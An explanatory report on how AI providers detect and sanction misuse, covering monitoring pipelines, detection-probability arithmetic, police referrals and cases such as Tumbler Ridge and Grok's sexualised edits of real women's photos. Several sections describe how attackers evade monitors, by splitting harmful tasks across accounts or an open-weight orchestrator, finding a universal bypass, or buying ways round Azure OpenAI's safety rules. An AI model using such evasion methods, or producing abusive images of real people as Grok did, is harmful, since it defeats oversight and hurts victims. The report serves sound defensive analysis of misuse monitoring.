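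The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, although the text describes a random selection, and the methods section mentions an unrelated statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs. One author, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive of Protenus, which DecenTrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists as the trial's sponsor. The difference between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one hospital, and staff elsewhere might react differently. The system would also have missed a repeat offence by any warned employee who used a colleague's login.

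A warning also comes too late for the first patient, whose privacy the employee has already violated. Hospitals accept this because blocking access could kill someone, and because one look usually does limited damage. The damage grows if nobody checks the logs. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, describes employees who looked at thousands of patients' records over several years before anyone stopped them.

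### Why hospital staff are easier to deter than launderers

A hospital employee has one identity at work, and her employer can fire her and perhaps end her career. She gains very little from reading a neighbour's file, so even a small chance of losing her job outweighs the benefit. She also can't easily look up the file elsewhere, because no other hospital has that neighbour's record.

A launderer can hide behind other people by paying someone to deposit the cash or by setting up a company in another person's name. If the bank closes that account, he can replace the helper. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks may correctly identify the helper without leading to the person who profits. The launderer can also try another bank. US banks are allowed to share their suspicions with each other, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million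 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing.

Banks also find it harder to tell whether activity is legitimate. A hospital can check whether a nurse was treating a patient, but a bank can rarely check whether a restaurant really sold the meals that supposedly account for its deposits. More of a bank's alerts are therefore likely to be false, and each one takes longer to investigate.

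Finally, the hospital told its employees the same night, whereas a bank must keep a SAR secret. Secrecy protects investigations, since a launderer who knew the police were interested could move his money. But it also means the report can't discourage him from continuing, because he doesn't know he is under suspicion. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that banks may tell a customer they have restricted an account because of suspected fraud, as long as they don't reveal whether a SAR exists.

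AI providers also have to decide whether to tell a user what they have noticed. A quick warning is likely to work best on someone with a work account who could lose their job and may not have known the rule. But someone with ten accounts under false names could use the warning to learn which requests were detected.

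## How likely is misuse of an AI model to be noticed?

An AI provider has to notice misuse before it can warn or ban a user or call the police. A popular chatbot has too many conversations for people to read, so software does nearly all the reading and employees review the small share it flags.

### From a conversation to a ban

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages for an investment fraud. The first check is a classifier that reads the conversation as it happens. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company does this with versions of Claude that each detect a specific kind of violation, and it can run several on a conversation at once.

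A single conversation may reveal little, since many people ask for help with a friendly message about money. Other software therefore analyses many conversations together. In a method that Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, a model summarises individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries. This can expose harms that are visible only across many conversations, such as click farms, which produce fake clicks and views. The model works from a list of harms, but is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that isn't on the list.

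*Clio* (2024) describes a related tool that groups similar conversations. The paper reports that the tool led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the network.

Next, people read some of what the software has flagged. A reviewer who finds a fraud can look for other accounts that seem to belong to the same person, perhaps because they share a payment card. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against thirty targets. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

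Each stage of detection misses some cases. If software flags 60% of frauds, and reviewers have time to read half of the flags and recognise 80% of the frauds they read, the provider notices 24% of frauds (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8).

### How weak checks can add up

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a provider can catch dangerous users even if it misses most of their requests. They consider a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks top experts. They assume that such a group would need many hours of advice, and so would have to send at least hundreds of queries. The provider needs to catch only one query to ban and report the user.

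If each harmful query has a probability q of detection, and the queries are independent of each other, then

chance of catching the user within n queries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In an example where people read only the 0.1% of queries that software rates as most suspicious, each query from a competent misuser has a 5% chance of being among them. Over 100 queries, the chance that people read at least one of the misuser's is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

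The result depends heavily on how many queries the misuser needs.

| Harmful queries needed | Caught, at 5% per query | Caught, at 1% per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that monitoring would be weaker if 1 to 30 very good answers were enough to make a weapon much easier to build. They doubt this, but say it may be a crux. AI agents, which can carry out a long task from a single instruction, have since made it harder to say what counts as a query. A provider that checks only the user's instructions may get only one chance to notice misuse, while a provider that checks every action the agent takes still gets many.

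Even a 99.4% chance of detecting each attacker may be too low if many people try. With 200 would-be attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them finishes all 100 queries undetected. One proposed rule would require the company to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the police have more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with its models. This rule assumes that the company catches the first few attackers.

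For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that a provider could tolerate missing more misuse. They expected AI to do damage mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper, and estimated that keeping losses below $100 million might only require stopping criminals from sending more than 100,000 queries, or about $1,000 of damage per query. The estimate assumes that AI is not far better at hacking than people are. Brown and colleagues point out that models can now find thousands of serious software flaws. One successful session could therefore do much more damage than the estimate implies.

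### When all the checks fail together

The formula treats each query as an independent chance to catch the user. Suppose half of all capable misusers know a method that gets past every check. The provider still catches 99.4% of the others, but that is 49.7% of all capable misusers, and more queries can't raise that share above 50%.

A provider could easily overlook this problem if it measured only its average detection rate per query. Say it detects 10% of the queries from one half of misusers and none from the other half. The average is 5%, the same as in the original example, but after 100 queries the provider has caught about 50% of misusers instead of 99.4%. It therefore needs to know how many people can get through a whole series of queries undetected. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose testing this by having several teams of biologists and AI specialists each try to get about 50 dangerous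 queries past the monitors.

Their plan also makes a universal method harder to find. It uses several different models as monitors, and some see only the question or only the answer, so a trick that fools one may not fool the rest. The provider also bans people for trying to trick the system, so they have little opportunity to practise on it. They could still practise on an imitation built from other models, and the proposed test lets the teams do so.

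Reading some queries at random helps too, because a misuser can't influence which ones are chosen. If people read a random 1% of queries, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the misuser's 100. That would raise the overall share of misusers caught from about 50% to about 81%, provided that the readers recognise what they see, but it would mean reading ten times as many queries as the plan's 0.1%.

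The provider has to act before the user finishes. If reviewers are always 60 queries behind, only the first 40 can lead to a ban in time, and the chance of stopping the user falls from 99.4% to 87%. If they are 90 queries behind, the chance falls to 40%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing the accounts of users who have many queries waiting for review. This is a preventive control, and it would sometimes delay biologists doing legitimate work.

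### Spreading the work over several accounts

If a misuser divides the 100 queries among ten accounts, the provider still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one query, because the total number of queries is the same. If the provider can link the accounts, one detection is enough to close all ten.

If the AI company can't link a misuser's accounts to each other, it closes only the account that sent the detected query. With a 5% chance of detection per query, someone who sends about 100 queries can expect about five detections. He loses at most about five accounts, which costs him about $100 at $20 each, and he finishes the job. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore want people to submit something like a passport before they can use a powerful biology model, so that it is hard for one person to hold several accounts.

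Splitting a task across accounts can also make each query less likely to be detected, since each account may contain only a harmless-looking piece. To measure this, Brown and colleagues built an automated attack that divided hacking exercises among separate conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier kinds.

The researchers then designed a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best standard monitor caught 55%. Both raised false alarms on 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added hardly any delay for about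 99% of the traffic.

Six people who could see how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it to find weaknesses. The monitor was good at detecting people who kept trying to trick the model, because they reused similar wording after switching accounts. This supports Greenblatt and Shlegeris's hope that a provider can stop misusers from practising. But Brown and colleagues accept that a careful enough attacker can still hide some of the evidence, and they found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

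### Most flags are false alarms

Real misuse is probably much rarer than in these simulations. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its software catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 99,899,000 |

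Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct, even though the software wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Banning everyone it flags would punish about 111 innocent people for each misuser, if each conversation came from a different person. The simulation's 1.47% false-alarm rate would produce almost 1.5 million false flags instead of 100,000.

Someone therefore has to check the flags, and the time this takes can become the main limit on detection. Checking every flag at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours. If the provider has time for only 10,000 flags and picks them at random, it finds about 89 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, or 9%, even though its software flags 90% of them.

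A second automated check would help. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 99% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 810 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, which they can read in about 150 hours. The second check discards 90 real cases, but reviewers can find the other 810. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag the word "virus", for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

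Published figures give only a rough idea of how often providers punish the wrong person. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Anthropic therefore reversed about 4% of appealed bans and 0.14% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher than either figure, since an innocent user may find it easier to open a new account than to appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. These bans cover violations of any company rule, such as the one against using Claude from an unsupported country, so most of the banned users may not have been trying to harm anyone.

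### Noticing misuse at the right moment

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested whether monitors notice misuse at a useful moment. They assembled 6,219 transcripts of AI agents at work and tried 17 monitor set-ups on them. In some transcripts, a user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. In others, an outsider had planted malicious instructions in something the agent read, such as an email.

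The monitors were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. A standard measure of this is how often a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored about 95% on split-up tasks and 99% on planted instructions. Small, cheap models also did well on split-up tasks, which matters because in the inspection game a provider reduces misuse by making review cheaper.

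Pramod and colleagues also marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a fake email from a company's IT department, sends it to staff, collects the passwords they send back and passes stolen data to the attacker. The window opens when the agent sets out to send the email and closes when it hands over the data.

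On split-up tasks, the monitors that judged actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. For the main model tested, this share averaged about 12 percentage points lower when the researchers fixed the alarm threshold in advance instead of choosing the best one afterwards.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. At most 3% of harmful transcripts got their first flag after the window had closed. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the fake email, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had nothing to do with harm.

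A provider that flags a user early has plenty of time to step in but little evidence of misuse. A company that tests its own staff with fake emails would write the same draft. If the provider blocks users at that point, it will sometimes block honest ones, as with the question about hacking a network. If it waits until the email is sent, it will have better evidence but less time to act.

Detecting misuse too late to stop it can't protect the victims, because nobody can take back stolen data. It can still lead to punishment, since a court can convict the offender months later if the log identifies him. But late detection lets him keep what he gained, so it can't deter a fraudster who risks losing only a $20 account.

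Providers may still be slow to step in, even though the share of late flags was low. The benchmark measured when software raised an alarm, and a flag may then wait days for a reviewer. The researchers also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, 100 million harmless conversations would produce 10 million false flags. With a limit of 2%, the main monitors had no workable setting in five of the six combinations of monitor and threat.

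Many monitors also raised an alarm on 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused just before doing something harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, because nothing bad happened. A provider that wants to deter people might disagree, since the user did attempt the misuse.

A single AI model wrote the agents' side of every transcript, and other AI models decided when the harm began. The researchers also warn that good results don't show whether a monitor would catch people who deliberately try to evade it.

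### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't compare that exchange with earlier ones. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may only be visible across several.

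Anthropic responded by restricting the arrangement. Since June 2026, it has generally required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who use them through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only across many requests. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If a victim complains two months later about misuse the software missed, there may be no record left to trace.

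Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, offers a compromise. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse, such as someone trying to develop cyberweapons or using stolen login details. The customer's own staff receive and investigate any flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*; Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

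If an employee misuses the model, sending the flag to her employer could work as well as monitoring in a hospital, because the employer knows who she is and can discipline her. But if the company itself is misusing the model, it receives the flag about its own misuse. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic offering it only to customers it has good reason to trust.

OpenAI is trying to keep zero retention instead. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to identify patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI announced the system before publishing the technical details, so outsiders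 could not check whether it worked. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

### Several providers and open-weight models

Even a provider that keeps every conversation can see only those on its own service. Suppose a misuser sends 20 queries to each of five companies, and each query has a 5% chance of being detected. Each company then has a 64% chance of catching him. The chance that at least one catches him is still 99.4%, but if that company bans him, he can continue at the other four. Using several companies is like using several accounts that nobody can link, and identity checks don't solve this unless the companies tell each other whom they have banned. Each company may also see only a harmless-looking part of the task, which lowers the chance of detection per query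 below 5%.

With an open-weight model, the developer gets no log of how people use it, so its chance of noticing misuse is close to zero. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say their approach doesn't help at all in this case. The developer can try to make the model safer before release, for instance by filtering its training data, but afterwards it has to rely on others to notice the harm. A fraud victim might go to the police, or a supplier might question an order for a dangerous chemical.

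Open-weight models can also make misuse of other models harder to detect. In Brown and colleagues' attack, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept the overall plan and sent small tasks to GPT-5.2, a stronger model, without the full context. It solved 37% to 40% of a set of difficult hacking exercises this way, and none on its own. An attacker who ran gpt-oss-120b on their own computer would keep the most incriminating part of the record there, where GPT-5.2's provider couldn't see it.

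Even excellent monitoring by providers misses people who misuse open-weight models outside their services. If providers caught 99.4% of the misusers on their services, but three in ten misusers ran an open-weight model instead, the overall chance of detection by a developer would be about 70%. That chance would fall further if better monitoring led more misusers to switch.

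## What happens to people who are caught misusing AI?

Once a provider notices misuse, it can warn, ban or sue the user, tell other companies about them, or report them to the police. A prosecutor may then take the user to court. A sanction that nobody else hears about can only change the behaviour of the person who receives it, so the table also lists who usually finds out about each one.

| Sanction | What the user loses | Who usually finds out |
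|---|---|---|
| Warning or interrupted chat | A few minutes | The user |
| Ban | An account and its history | The user |
| Notice to other providers | Access to their services too | The companies involved |
| Civil suit | Anonymity, websites, possibly money | Anyone who follows the news |
| Referral to the police | Privacy, sometimes liberty | The police, sometimes the press |
| Prosecution | Money, a job, a clean record or liberty | The public |

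### Warnings and bans

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. It is unclear whether a warning would work as well on someone using a chatbot at home as it did on the hospital employees. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement gave no number of chats ended or accounts paused, so outsiders can't check.

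According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company disables a user's account if its reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

Bans are common, and Anthropic alone imposed more than a million in half a year. They are also mostly private. At OpenAI, for example, most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. Since July 2026, however, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the child's account over violence. A teenager may well care more about their parents finding out than about losing the account.

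Providers also describe some bans in public reports. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A scammer who reads about this learns that OpenAI sometimes catches people like him, but he may be reassured to learn that some of them lost only an account.

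### Telling other providers

A ban is a mild penalty if the user can switch to another provider. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) therefore argues for a central reporting system that would alert other developers. If all the large providers took part, a user caught once could lose access to all of them and be left with open-weight models.

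Banks already share some of their suspicions in this way. AI companies don't seem to publish how often they share theirs, though OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) stresses that stopping online predators requires coordination among many organisations. Sharing would also make mistakes more harmful. A security professional wrongly banned by one provider can switch to another, unless all providers use the same list.

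### Microsoft's suit over stolen accounts

Providers can also go to court themselves. In December 2024, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to let it seize the infrastructure and software of ten people whose names it didn't know. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft claims they used stolen API keys, which are codes that give a program access to a customer's account. They allegedly sold access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, along with ways around its safety rules. Users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

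Two months later, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four of the developers, men in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said one aim of the suit was to deter others. The company had also traced two members of the group to Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names.

There seems to be no public final judgment, so the clearest result is that people who called themselves "Fiz" and "Drago" lost their anonymity. That could be a serious penalty for someone who needs an employer or a bank to trust him. Collecting money would be harder, since an American court has little power over a defendant in Iran. We don't know whether the suit deterred similar groups, because nobody has compared their activity before and after it, the way researchers compared the number of attacks before and after police closed booters. A company is unlikely to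 go to this much trouble over one fraudster with a $20 account.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

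O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's software had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They concluded that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI banned her. But they did not see "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before it would contact the police.

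According to the newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026), the software had flagged the account for gun violence and planning, and members of the safety team had recommended telling the Canadian authorities. If so, at least some employees recognised the danger and the company still decided not to act.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the police released her name. It then gave the account to investigators.

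OpenAI noticed her eight months before the attack, which would have been early enough to stop her, but she only lost an account that she could replace. The ban may even have made her harder to watch, because reviewers looking at the second account would not have known about the conversations on the first. A harsher penalty after the attack couldn't have deterred her either, if she expected to die. That left intervening beforehand, and it is unknown whether the police would have found enough to act on if OpenAI had called them in June.

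OpenAI has since changed its rule for contacting the police. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

She also wrote that OpenAI had made the criteria more flexible "several months ago", which suggests that the new criteria were in place before the shooting. If so, they would have helped only if OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. She didn't mention such a review in the letter, but she promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how readily the software flags violence.

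### Referrals to the police and prosecutions

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report for the second half of 2026, due in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those numbers.

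ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI referred at most about one in a million of them that quarter. The risk of referral for violent users alone is unknown, because nobody knows how many there are.

Even less is known about other providers. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases in six weeks in which Anthropic reported a conversation to the police, one involving alleged threats against its chief executive. Anthropic had published no threshold for reporting either.

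A referral to law enforcement can lead to arrest, as it did in a Florida case. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff in May 2026. Officers checked that the woman was safe and found that he had also been sending her threats. They arrested him the same month.

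He faced up to 25 years in prison. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years of probation, in a deal that left him without a felony conviction. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) adds that he must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, stay away from the woman and own no guns. He also lost his job at Goldman Sachs. The referral may have prevented a murder, but nobody can know whether he would have gone through with it.

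In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, the police accused a farmer of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him not to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's answers.

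The Florida file also contained only the user's side of the conversation. That makes it harder to judge what he meant, because a message that sounds like a plan could be part of a story the chatbot was helping to write.

Prosecutions get far more attention than bans, and news of the Florida case reached China. Readers might conclude that OpenAI is watching, even if they have no idea how likely a referral is. But both cases were about violence, and the published rule, which refers to a risk of "imminent and credible" harm to others, fits a planned shooting much better than an investment fraud. The fraudster with the $20 account could reasonably expect OpenAI to do no more than ban him, unless a victim complains and the police seek his records.

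### When the police ask first

Police and other authorities can ask a provider for data about someone they already suspect. The first three columns of figures in the table cover July to December 2025 and come from an OpenAI report. The last column covers January to June 2026 and comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | Received, late 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, early 2026 |
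|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment data | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794, possibly because investigators had become more aware that chat logs can be evidence, or because there were more users to ask about. The figures leave out US national security requests, which OpenAI can report only as a range (0 to 249 in late 2025).

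These requests show that a log can expose a user long after the provider's software missed him, as long as the log still exists and the account can be traced to a real person. The number of requests doesn't measure how often AI is misused, because someone who asks a chatbot how to remove a bloodstain might interest the police without having used it to cause any harm.

### May a provider report a user, or must it?

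American law generally lets providers report dangerous users but doesn't clearly require them to. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to people's messages, but de Mello Barreto explains that one exception allows a company to tell the authorities when it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. APPSO described the same legal position in August 2026.

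By contrast, a provider that finds child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times its rate of police referrals in the third quarter. The two can't be compared directly, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or the same image. Some of the gap must come from differences in how common each problem is and how easy it is to recognise, and the legal duty probably explains some of it too.

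Even this law does not require companies to search for the material. American courts have upheld it partly for that reason, and one appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and a company that searches on the government's orders could count as part of the government.

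The same distinction creates a loophole, because a company that must report whatever it finds may look less carefully. It could also avoid seeing conversations at all by encrypting them or running its models on users' own devices. For this reason, de Mello Barreto also considers requiring companies to keep records, as American banks have had to do since 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records.

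### What Canada has proposed

After the shooting, the Canadian government called OpenAI's silence a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) lists self-harm, suicide and violence as the crises the bill covers.

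Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require companies to disclose their thresholds for reporting users (Digital Watch, *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*). A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police (GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* describes its powers). Like the American law on child abuse material, the bill would not require companies to search their users' conversations. Its definition of harmful content includes incitement to violence and terrorism, but not fraud or hacking, so the bill would probably do little about the kinds of misuse that providers' threat reports describe most often.

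None of this is in force. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Ten months after the shooting, the changed referral rule is still OpenAI's own policy, and the company could change it again.

Pressure for stricter laws grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change that would hold someone accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge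 ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Families of the victims are also suing OpenAI in California.

### Would more referrals expose innocent people?

A company that fears being sued or fined for failing to report a killer has a reason to report anyone who sounds alarming, much as banks file reports to protect themselves. An *Epoch Times* article raises this objection to the AI provisions of the Canadian bill, which combine unclear duties with penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most flags are false alarms, so a company that reported every one would mostly be sending the police to innocent people.

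The information is also unusually personal. In 2018, the US Supreme Court gave mobile phone location records stronger protection because they reveal so much about the owner's life. De Mello Barreto points out that a conversation with a chatbot can reveal intimate thoughts directly, so courts might demand more safeguards for it than for bank records. Department of Justice Canada's constitutional statement on the new bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

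OpenAI's staff, rather than its software, decide whom to report to the police. They read the flagged conversations, a smaller group investigates the serious cases, and mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. This should remove many of the false alarms. But under the new rule, reviewers are expected to act on vaguer signs than before, so they will almost certainly report more harmless people along with more dangerous ones. OpenAI could show how well its reviewers do by publishing how many referrals the police considered justified.

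Another reply is to limit the purpose of the monitoring. De Mello Barreto suggests a legal duty could cover only a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The law could bar the police from using the data for lesser crimes, require companies to delete it after a fixed period, and let people sue if someone misuses their records. These limits would protect most users, but a duty that narrow wouldn't have covered Tumbler Ridge.

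The harm done by a mistaken report also depends on how the police respond. A short visit to check that everyone is safe does an innocent person much less harm than 54 days in custody. If officers usually began with a visit, a provider could justify reporting users on weaker evidence.

APPSO raises a worry that is harder to answer, which is that people who fear being reported will stop confiding in chatbots. Some of them might have calmed down or found help through the conversation. Fear of a referral could also lead people to hide their plans from a chatbot rather than abandon them. The Florida man did not need ChatGPT to threaten his former girlfriend. If he had known that OpenAI might call the FBI, he could have kept his plans to himself, and the police would have had only the messages he sent to her.

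## Does being identifiable deter individual users of AI?

Becker's condition implies that the easiest people to deter are those a provider can identify and who have a job, money or a reputation to lose. Hospital employees fit that description, and one email stopped almost all recipients from looking at the record again. Most AI users have no employer reading their logs. Within two weeks in January 2026, the social network X tried a threat, then a restriction to traceable users, and then a block against the same kind of misuse.

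### Three measures in twelve days

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Anyone on X can address Grok in a public post, and its reply, including any image it makes, appears underneath. After xAI let Grok edit photographs in December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in pictures the women had posted themselves.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, estimated just over three million.

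X first responded by threatening users. IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding'* (2026) reports that on 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and added "We're not kidding". X's safety account warned of suspensions and legal trouble the same day. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had not changed Grok.

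By 9 January, only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's account on X (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). X later said this would help ensure that abusers "can be held accountable". On 14 January, X announced a technical block that stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reports both X's explanation and the block.

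### What the counts show

Several groups counted images along the way, though no two used quite the same definition.

| Dates of the count | Latest measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | None | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| 5–6 January | Threat | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 85% of all images |
| 13–14 January | Paying users only, plus unannounced refusals | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
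| 19 February – 27 March | Technical block | About 3% of image conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person on request |

The first and third rows come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They are the only two rows that measure the same thing.

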